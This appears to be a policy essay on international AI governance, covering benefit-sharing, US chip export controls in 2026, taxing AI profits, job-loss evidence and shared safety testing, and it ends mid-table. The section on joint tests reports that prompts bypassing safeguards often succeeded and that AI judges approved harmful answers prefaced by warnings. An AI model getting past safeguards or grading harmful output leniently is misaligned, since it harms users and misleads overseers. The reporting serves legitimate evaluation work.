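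Confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms, need less proof of compliance than arms limits do. In September the United States proposed that states voluntarily describe how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. These descriptions would reveal procedures rather than code, and might show that some armies have no such procedures. Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships or aircraft would probably do more to prevent a clash. Each side could see for itself whether the other's vehicles kept their distance, as under the naval agreement of 1972, and officers could use a crisis line to explain a malfunction.

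A state can benefit from keeping people and independent sensors in its nuclear warning chain even without inspections, because they protect it from its own false alarms. This is easiest for countries whose submarines would survive a first strike, since their leaders can wait before responding. A government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes will be harder to persuade, and protecting those weapons better may do more to keep humans in charge than another declaration.

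## Sharing access to AI, its income and the cost of lost jobs

A country with no frontier AI company gives up little by promising not to train dangerous models. But it has little reason to make that promise, or to stop a foreign company from training them on its soil, unless it gets something in return. Other governments could offer benefit-sharing, which means giving the country access to AI or the resources it requires, or a share of the income from it. Governments have offered a similar exchange in nuclear technology for about seventy years, with mixed results.

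### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it never became the uranium bank he had described. Governments preferred to deal with each other directly, and the United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries and trained their scientists.

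The IAEA instead runs a technical cooperation programme. A government proposes a project, such as a radiotherapy clinic, and the agency provides equipment, training and experts. The United States pays about a quarter of the programme's budget, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety*, the major donors fund the programme mainly so that the other members will go on supporting inspections. The donors regard inspections as the agency's most important job, whereas most developing countries think technical cooperation matters just as much.

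The programme rewarded restraint only loosely, because the IAEA also helped countries that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments at odds with the United States seem to have received more help after making significant concessions on non-proliferation, but they could qualify without making any.

Critics complain that civilian nuclear help spread skills and equipment that are useful for weapons. In the best-known case, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. That help came through deals between governments, and the complaint about the IAEA's own programme is narrower. The agency budgeted about $1.3 million between 1995 and 1999 for work related to Iran's Bushehr power station, which Washington strongly opposed. GAO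 (2009) found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria together received more than $55 million from 1997 to 2007. That averages about $1.25 million per country a year, which would not pay for much of a weapons programme, although a few well-trained engineers can contribute more to one than the cost of their training suggests.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this did. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries that received IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for such help. Hymans (2011), whose main case is Yugoslavia, argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's weapons work. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues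 more convincingly that sharing was fairly safe because governments worried about proliferation from the start and intervened to prevent it.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, has adapted Eisenhower's idea to AI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, and open to most states that accept three commitments:

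- Safety regulation: members hold frontier AI in their territory to common standards, which cover only catastrophic risks. A model without dangerous capabilities falls outside the agreement.
- Benefit-sharing: the states that gain most from AI pay to spread its benefits, especially to members in the global South.
- Non-proliferation: members coordinate their export controls and security rules so that outsiders cannot build, buy or steal high-risk systems.

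Each commitment is meant to support the others. The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls stop non-members from using weaker rules to attract developers. A central organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check the results, and a state that failed to comply could lose access to frontier chips and models.

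That threat is much stronger than anything in the IAEA's aid programme, because AI is useful in almost every industry. But it depends on the allies' control of the chip supply chain, and O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build an independent one. If China succeeds, an expelled state will be able to buy from China instead. China already offers developing countries technology with fewer conditions, so the club's offer would have to be generous from the start.

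The proposal also assumes that private companies do most frontier development and that governments regulate them honestly. Both assumptions look weaker when governments regard AI as a military asset. Hatz reports the further criticism that arrangements led by a club of advanced states can deepen the divide between them and other countries. O'Keefe would give the receiving countries the main say in what they get. This would help, but the leading members would still decide who could buy chips.

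### What countries could share

A state might take its share of the benefits and then leave the agreement. O'Keefe worries mainly that a state will leave with chips or model weights, so it matters whether the giver can take a benefit back.

| What a country receives | Value to the country | Risk of spreading danger | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | High for firms, schools and clinics, but leaves them dependent | Fairly low, because the developer can watch for misuse | Yes, at once |
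| Rented compute | High if it has skilled engineers | Moderate, because it can train its own models | Yes, but it keeps what it has trained |
| Chips on its own soil | Higher, because it controls their use | High in large numbers | Hardly |
| Model weights | Very high, because it can adapt the model and run it alone | High if the model has dangerous capabilities | No |
| Training for its people | Lasting, but slow to arrive | Low for ordinary uses, higher for frontier research | No |
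| Money | Flexible | Low while others control the sale of chips | Only future payments |

Sharing AI is safest when the supplier can cut off access, but the risk of losing access makes it worth less to the country that receives it. For example, a health ministry would be unwise to build its hospitals' record system around a foreign model that it might lose access to during a trade dispute.

A guarantee of supply could reduce this problem. In 2019 the IAEA opened a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. A country that keeps its safeguards commitments can buy from the store if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An AI equivalent might be a reserve of computing capacity in several countries, running models that developers had agreed to supply. A country would lose access only after an independent finding of serious misuse. The reserve would be less reassuring than the fuel store,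 because uranium keeps for decades, while a model soon becomes outdated and its developer could refuse to provide the next one.

For most countries, the best starting offer is probably guaranteed use of models, along with training and some money. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends that the United States help partners obtain useful AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. This would suit a country that mainly wants better clinics, but India or Brazil, which may want to build AI as well as use it, could see the offer as a way to keep them as customers.

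### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States has a system for deciding who may buy advanced chips, but it doesn't offer the kind of bargain O'Keefe describes. The outgoing Biden administration came closest in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. The rule placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, capped many shipments to most other countries, and applied the strictest controls to countries under American arms embargoes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Nury Turkel of the Hudson Institute objected that controls should constrain adversaries rather than allies (Turkel). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

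Sales to China itself became a little easier. Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has considered applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case, rather than refusing them by default. In exchange, the US government takes a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). More powerful chips remain under stricter control.

The rule that the department issued on 16 November 2026 deals mainly with third countries. Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres, which gave them the computing power without the hardware ever entering China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the new requirements:

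- Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power.
- Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month.

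The rule also formally ends the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, and that the restriction covers non-Chinese customers that train models on behalf of Chinese customers.

The computing limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's top speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this is about 750 Nvidia H100s. If those chips run at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, they do

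750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

A Chinese company that rented just under the limit could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶. The rule therefore allows ordinary business and moderate research, but makes it hard to rent enough computing power at one site to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one. The company could still rent from several unconnected data centres, but training a single model across them would be difficult.

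### Security and the incentive to cooperate

The security case for the rule is fairly strong. A model trained in Malaysia is as useful to its Chinese owner as one trained in Shenzhen, so a control on hardware alone leaves a gap. If the United States wants its lead to last long enough to improve safety, or wants something to trade in negotiations, it has good reason to close that gap. Controls also let sellers insist on knowing who uses their chips, which any future inspectorate would need to know.

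But Singapore's experience is discouraging for countries that are asked to cooperate. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* cites 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, although only 1% of the chips were used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. Singapore had opened its own investigation into suspected false declarations in February 2025 and supported an American inspection that June, but it still ended up on the list. Countries in the nuclear regime accept inspections partly because doing so helps them buy technology. If a government that helps American inspectors is treated much like one that does not, others will have less reason to help.

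Countries can still earn better treatment under the rule, because officials will consider their export controls and cooperation on enforcement when deciding on licences. According to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Indonesia has no dedicated export control law and Thailand has not fully put its own into effect. The pressure may therefore produce useful reforms. Singapore has already begun talks on trusted access. But a discretionary licence is a weaker incentive than a published promise to remove a country from the list once it meets certain conditions.

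The exemption for American companies makes the bargain look worse. A Malaysian operator needs a licence for new chips, while a nearby American competitor only has to report them. Malaysians can still use AI through American cloud companies, but Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that the country's "ambition to be the place where the computing sits" suffers. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of investment related to data centres since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

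China's foreign ministry called the US chip export rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report, suggests that the dispute may affect the two countries' first official dialogue on AI safety. Controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which would be harder for a future inspectorate to count than Nvidia's. A threat to withhold American chips would also matter less to China.

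Frequent changes in US policy also make it hard for foreign governments to plan around access to advanced AI chips. The United States issued a worldwide system of controls in January 2025, abandoned it four months later, eased sales to China the following January and tightened controls on third countries in November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside these controls, so the new rule may exceed the department's legal authority. Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* reports that four more bills on chip security await a vote in Congress.

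Controls and benefit-sharing can work together, because countries are more likely to accept conditions on something they cannot easily get elsewhere. For this to work, the United States would have to commit to providing access when a country meets the conditions. At the end of 2026, it had strong controls but only a vague promise of access.

### Who taxes the profits

Even if a country has excellent access to AI, much of the income from it may go abroad. Suppose an insurer pays its claims clerks $900,000 a year, of which the government collects 20%, or $180,000, and then replaces them with an American AI agent. If the agent costs $300,000 a year, the insurer saves $600,000. A 25% tax on profits gives the government $150,000 of that, so it loses only $30,000 a year. But if the supplier has no serious competitor and charges $800,000, the insurer saves only $100,000 and the government recovers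 $25,000, leaving it with a loss of $155,000. Competition between AI suppliers can therefore affect a customer country's budget at least as much as the number of jobs lost.

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office. A supplier that sells AI over the internet may not need one. Its profit is then taxed in the country where it keeps its staff and intellectual property, or in a low-tax country where it has a subsidiary. Since American companies own most of the world's AI compute, much of the tax on these profits will probably go to the US government or not be collected at all.

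The global minimum tax addresses the low-tax subsidiaries. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits, wherever they book them. If a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, governments can collect the missing 10%, or $100 million before some deductions. The country where the group booked the profit has the first claim to this extra tax, followed by the parent company's country and then other countries where the group operates.

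This order removes most of the gain from staying out. If a tax haven charges less than 15%, the company pays the difference to another government, so the haven gives up revenue without attracting more business. AI regulators could apply the same principle by requiring a company that avoided a safety rule in one country to meet it before selling in the others.

This kind of coordination can make staying out unprofitable for a small state but still have to make an exception for a large one, as it did for the United States. The United States never adopted the system and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the second and third claims, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Countries can still collect the extra tax on profits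 that those groups book within their borders. The agreement has survived, but its strongest enforcement tools do not apply to the companies that dominate AI.

The minimum tax would not help the clerks' government much in any case, because the supplier books no profit there. A companion proposal would have helped by letting customers' countries tax a quarter of the very largest multinationals' profits above a 10% margin. For example, if a company had $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit, $30 billion of that profit would be above the margin, and customers' countries could tax $7.5 billion of it. A country with 1% of the sales could tax $75 million, raising about $19 million at a 25% rate. Negotiators published a treaty text in 2023, but it never took effect. UN members are now negotiating a separate tax convention, which includes rules on services sold across borders, and aim to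 finish in 2027. The United States withdrew from those talks in February 2025.

Governments can tax digital services without an international agreement, as several European countries do, but they risk trade retaliation. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after US President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become very large compared with the world economy. A company that signs takes on little expected cost, because such profits are unlikely, and may earn goodwill from employees and governments.

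Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. In a world economy of $110 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Profit in the slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $110 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $990 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $900 billion | $180 billion |
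| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $2 trillion | $189.9 billion |

The company would give away about 9.5% of its profit, or roughly $190 billion. That is close to the $212 billion in official development aid that rich countries reported in 2024, but only about $23 for each person on Earth. The ordinary US corporate tax of 21%, if it applied to the whole profit, would raise $420 billion, all of which would go to the US government.

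The payment also depends heavily on one company earning most of the profit. If four companies earned $500 billion each, the total profit would be the same, but each would owe only 1% of $390 billion. Together they would pay $15.6 billion, about a twelfth as much. A company could reduce its payment in the same way by splitting itself up, unless the contract prevented it. It could also keep its profit low by spending everything on new data centres.

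Enforcement would be even harder. A company that earned almost 2% of world output would have more money than most governments, and its shareholders would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. OpenAI's history suggests that they might succeed. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, but in 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. That stake may prove very valuable, but the original promise lasted only six years. A windfall clause would be a useful supplement to the right to tax, especially if governments write it into law while its expected cost still seems low, but it would be a poor substitute.

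### Evidence on lost jobs

Many of these proposals assume that AI will shift a lot of income from workers to the owners of AI companies. Studies so far have found signs of trouble for young workers in a few occupations, but no large fall in overall employment.

The main evidence of harm is the study of young Americans by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same companies, which removes the effect of a company doing badly overall. The fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 was concentrated in work that AI can automate, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. But the method cannot fully rule out other causes that affect particular occupations. For example, technology companies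 had hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and might have cut back even without AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 2%. Users saved around 3% of their working time.

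The two findings are compatible. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 15%, total employment falls by only 1.2%, too little to stand out in an average for the whole occupation. The Danish study also mostly follows people who already have jobs, so it would tend to miss graduates who did not find work.

Two studies from 2026 found little sign that AI had reduced employment so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of the executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, used an American household survey to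 compare workers whose tasks are often given to AI with workers whose tasks rarely are. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the first group since late 2022. Young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, though it may not be obvious which findings would suit it, since its chief executive has repeatedly warned of large job losses.

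These studies mainly measure the effects of chatbots and early coding tools. The agents of 2026 can work alone for much longer, and firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. The evidence is a good reason not to design a treaty around mass unemployment that has not happened, but it gives much weaker support for expecting job losses to stay small.

The data also come almost entirely from rich countries. The closest evidence on workers who sell services across borders is a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou of freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. After the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in exposed occupations such as writing got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than those in other occupations. These effects are modest, but they appeared within months, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without having to dismiss anyone.

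### What a state can do alone

A government does not need a treaty to support people who lose their jobs. It can extend unemployment benefits, retrain workers or subsidise the wages of new graduates. It can also rely less on taxing wages, for instance by charging value-added tax on digital services that consumers buy from abroad. Denmark, for example, has generous unemployment insurance and retraining, which would help with job losses from AI much as they do with job losses from trade.

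International agreement matters when money or employers can move abroad. A country that taxes AI companies heavily may lose them, or their profits, to a neighbour, so a common minimum rate helps. A country also cannot tax profits that existing treaties assign to another country, however good its own laws are. A tax on firms that replace workers with AI works less well if only one country adopts it, because foreign competitors can automate without paying it and take those firms' customers.

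For a rich country, the difficulty is mostly domestic politics. The United States could tax its AI companies more heavily and compensate its own displaced workers without other countries' agreement. The Philippines cannot tax most of those companies' profits, and it may have to compensate a much larger share of its workers.

### What service exporters could claim

The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and other outsourced office work, which employed around 1.8 million people, according to the industry's association. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs more than five million. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI agent, the Philippines loses export income, wages and tax, while the bank and its AI supplier keep the savings. Unlike the insurer and its clerks, the bank and the call centre workers are in different countries.

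The Philippines has no obvious legal claim. Trade agreements limit the barriers governments put on imports, but they do not require customers to keep buying from people when a machine is cheaper. The Philippines also took much of this work from higher-wage countries, so it would be awkward for it to argue that jobs belong to the places that have them.

A better argument for compensation is that it is part of what countries offer in return for cooperation. Europe made a similar bargain through its Stabex scheme, which from 1975 paid African, Caribbean and Pacific countries when their earnings from exports such as coffee and cocoa fell well below the recent average. Governments could claim without proving that anybody had wronged them. An AI version could pay out when a country's earnings from services exposed to AI fell sharply for several years. Nobody would have to work out how much of the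 fall AI had caused, which economists struggle to do even with payroll records from a single country.

Stabex also shows the main danger, which is that many countries may claim at once. When commodity prices collapsed around 1980, the scheme could pay only about half of what countries were due. AI losses would probably also arrive together. Suppose that the Philippines lost 30% of its outsourcing income, or $11.4 billion a year. If the $189.9 billion windfall payment were divided equally among the world's people, the Philippines' 115 million people would receive about $2.7 billion, less than a quarter of the loss. The windfall would cover more of the loss if the money went mainly to the countries that lost most, but other poor countries that never had call centres would have good reason to object.

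Some service exporters may gain more from access to AI than from compensation. A Manila firm with reliable access to the best models could sell tax preparation or medical billing that its staff check and correct, rather than basic telephone support. Fewer people would do each job, but more of the income would stay in the country. The Philippines could ask for guaranteed access and temporary income support in return for accepting safety rules and export controls. It has little power to demand this alone. A group that included India would be much harder to refuse, because American AI companies want Indian customers and the US government wants India's help in preventing chip smuggling.

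## Common standards against social harms

A country that bargains for access to foreign AI also exposes itself to the harm that AI can do. It often cannot enforce its laws against the developer, and few developers will build a special version for a small market. Common standards could help with both problems, provided governments can agree on what counts as harm.

### Social harms that cross borders

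Chatbots can change political opinions, at least in experiments. Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one side in an election. Likely Trump voters in the United States moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. The effect is probably smaller outside an experiment, because a real campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to the chatbot.

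False content already causes large losses through fraud. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. Hong Kong can prosecute the fraudsters it catches, but an international rule could oblige other governments to preserve evidence, and developers everywhere to mark synthetic video in a format that any country's software can read. Criminals will remove the marks or use tools that don't add them, so the duty to preserve evidence would probably do more against fraud.

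Some of the worst harm is to children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Chatbots can also fail people in distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people. A bad answer could affect any of them, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse. National law can punish a company after a death, but a common rule could require developers to test before release how their models respond to such users, in the languages those users speak.

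The evidence on discrimination is clearest for facial recognition. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of software that police used to search a national database. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. For black women the figure was nearly 10%. An international test using faces from many populations would let a police force in Nairobi or Jakarta learn about such errors before it bought the software. The test would do much less to limit surveillance, because the governments that should enforce limits often buy the software themselves.

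### What the joint tests have found

A rule shared between countries requires a test whose results other governments will accept. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is working on such tests. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network, which does not include China, was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025.

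The network has published three joint tests. A pilot in November 2024 compared the members' methods, and the second test, in February 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two open-weight models would help with crimes, reveal private information or infringe copyright, and whether tricks could bypass their safeguards. Human reviewers judged about 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, and the models did worst on prompts that tried to bypass their safeguards.

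The institutes also had another AI model score the answers, since human reviewers are slow and expensive. Its scores differed from the reviewers' on nearly 19% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice.

The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Agents behaved safely in roughly 40% of the English tasks, and the highest rate for any model in any language was about 57%. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time, usually by being too lenient.

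A government cannot tell from these results which products are safe. The institutes did not disclose which model got which score, and all the models are now old. The language test used a single run and few reviewers. In the cybersecurity part of the third test, agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some may have looked less capable than they were. Even a better test might not predict how models behave in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested.

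The institutes have learned more from the tests about how to test models than about the models themselves, which was the tests' stated purpose. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, covering how to choose tests, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable. But its members have published no joint test of a 2026 model, and the United States did not take part in the third exercise.

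Members also have very unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviews the published records and finds that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya progressed from reviewing Kiswahili answers to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the records do not show it running a model. Canada's role was similar, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes best able to notice these errors had the least control over the scoring. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member.

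### From a test to a certificate

A test affects companies only after several further steps. Suppose that Kenya wants to stop AI agents from helping criminals steal through mobile payments.

1. Measurement: institutes give agents fraud tasks in Kiswahili, some of which Kenyan researchers have already written, and record how often the agents behave safely.
2. Agreed test: Kenya and its partners fix the tasks, the settings, the scoring method and a pass mark, say 95%.
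3. National law: Kenya's parliament forbids companies to sell agents that handle payments unless they pass.
4. Audit: an approved laboratory tests the product that customers will actually use, and repeats the test after major updates.
5. Recognition: Tanzania, where Kiswahili is also widely spoken, accepts the Kenyan certificate. France accepts the laboratory's general findings but adds a test in French.

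For agents and fraud, governments have done some of the first step and a little of the second. The second is harder than it looks, partly because small tests give imprecise results. If an agent passes 95 of 100 tasks, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, so a second laboratory might fail the same product. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 93.5% to 96%. A biased judge is a worse problem because adding tasks doesn't correct the bias. An agent that behaves safely in 900 of 1,000 tasks would score 95% and be certified if a lenient judge missed half of the 100 failures.

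Countries can avoid a lot of duplicate work by recognising each other's audits. If 20 companies each sell an agent in ten countries, separate national audits would mean 200 assessments instead of 20. Governments already do this for simpler products. Finland, Germany and South Korea, for example, have agreed to recognise Singapore's security label for devices such as routers and cameras. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for shared technical protocols, proposes something like a nutrition label for AI, with measurements that are comparable across countries. It also warns that standards can become trade barriers if established companies shape them or small firms cannot afford to comply. A Kenyan start-up should therefore not have to pay for the same audit as Google if its product is much less risky.

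### Certifying countries instead of companies

The number of recognition agreements needed between pairs of countries grows quickly as more countries take part, reaching 45 for ten countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification instead. An International AI Organization would certify that a country regulates AI adequately, and the country's own regulator would oversee its companies.

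Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to get certified. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country might also have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate, in which case a government that exempted an uncertified country would risk losing access to other members' markets.

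The scheme has advantages over international inspection of companies. Foreign inspectors would have less access to frontier developers' secrets, and a developing country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. The weakest part is the import ban, which Trager and colleagues would apply to any product with uncertified AI in its supply chain. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a car door. A ban on the AI services would be much easier to apply.

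### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) judges how well countries regulate air safety, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and assesses how well countries apply them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that all three check whether countries adopt good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them.

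| System | Who audits | What a failing country may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO teams examine the national safety regulator | Other governments may refuse new flights by its airlines |
| Shipping | IMO auditors examine the state; officials in foreign ports inspect its ships | Ports inspect and detain its ships more often, and owners may register elsewhere |
| Money laundering | Experts from other countries examine laws and practice | Foreign banks check its payments more closely, and investment may fall |

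The penalties come mostly from other governments and markets rather than from the organisations. An ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator in early 2015. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December and did not restore it until April 2025.

Shipping is the most relevant precedent for dealing with companies that move to avoid regulation. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with lax rules, so ports inspect foreign ships themselves. European and Canadian ports detain about 4% of the ships they inspect. AI regulators could similarly test a product in the countries where customers use it, even if its developer is based elsewhere.

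A listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can hurt a country even without formal sanctions. Kida and Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund estimated that being on FATF's "grey list" of countries under closer watch reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that most were much weaker at putting them into practice. AI auditors would face the same problem, because a government can adopt a good law without hiring anyone who understands AI.

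Aviation has by far the best results. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculate that the risk of a passenger dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Risk was roughly halving every decade before ICAO made its audits compulsory in 1999 and has fallen slightly faster since, so the audits can explain only a small part of the improvement. ICAO's common standards, which date from the 1940s, may account for more. But better engines, collision warnings, flight simulators and thorough crash investigations also made flying safer, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Airlines also have a strong interest in safety because crashes attract wide attention. An AI regulator could not expect as much help from the market, because far fewer people notice when a chatbot gives bad advice to a teenager.

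### Three sets of rules at the end of 2026

The Council of Europe's framework convention is the closest thing to a global treaty on AI's social effects. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention to countries outside Europe. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the convention requires parties to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, and that its transparency rules include telling users when content is AI-generated.

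The convention is weaker than its legal form suggests. Each party decides how to apply it to private companies. The EU will do so mainly through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whereas Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". Twenty-one parties had signed by October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report, points out that governments gain credit for signing without having to change much at home. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties would interpret it and monitor what the parties do, which may be one reason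 governments are hesitating to ratify.

The EU's AI Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, and some companies whose systems produce results that people use there. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain harmful manipulation, the exploitation of children's vulnerabilities and the mass collection of facial images to build recognition databases. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. People in other countries benefit if a developer finds it cheaper to sell one compliant version everywhere, but not if it makes a separate version for Europe or doesn't sell there.

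The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions in many other countries, so these laws do not cover some of the most intrusive surveillance.

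China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and further rules for AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026. The companion rules had an effect before they came into force. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable humanlike custom agents. But the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to protect a Brazilian who uses a Chinese open-weight model.

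| Rules | Who has to comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify; each decides how to cover companies | Not in force; one ratification out of five |
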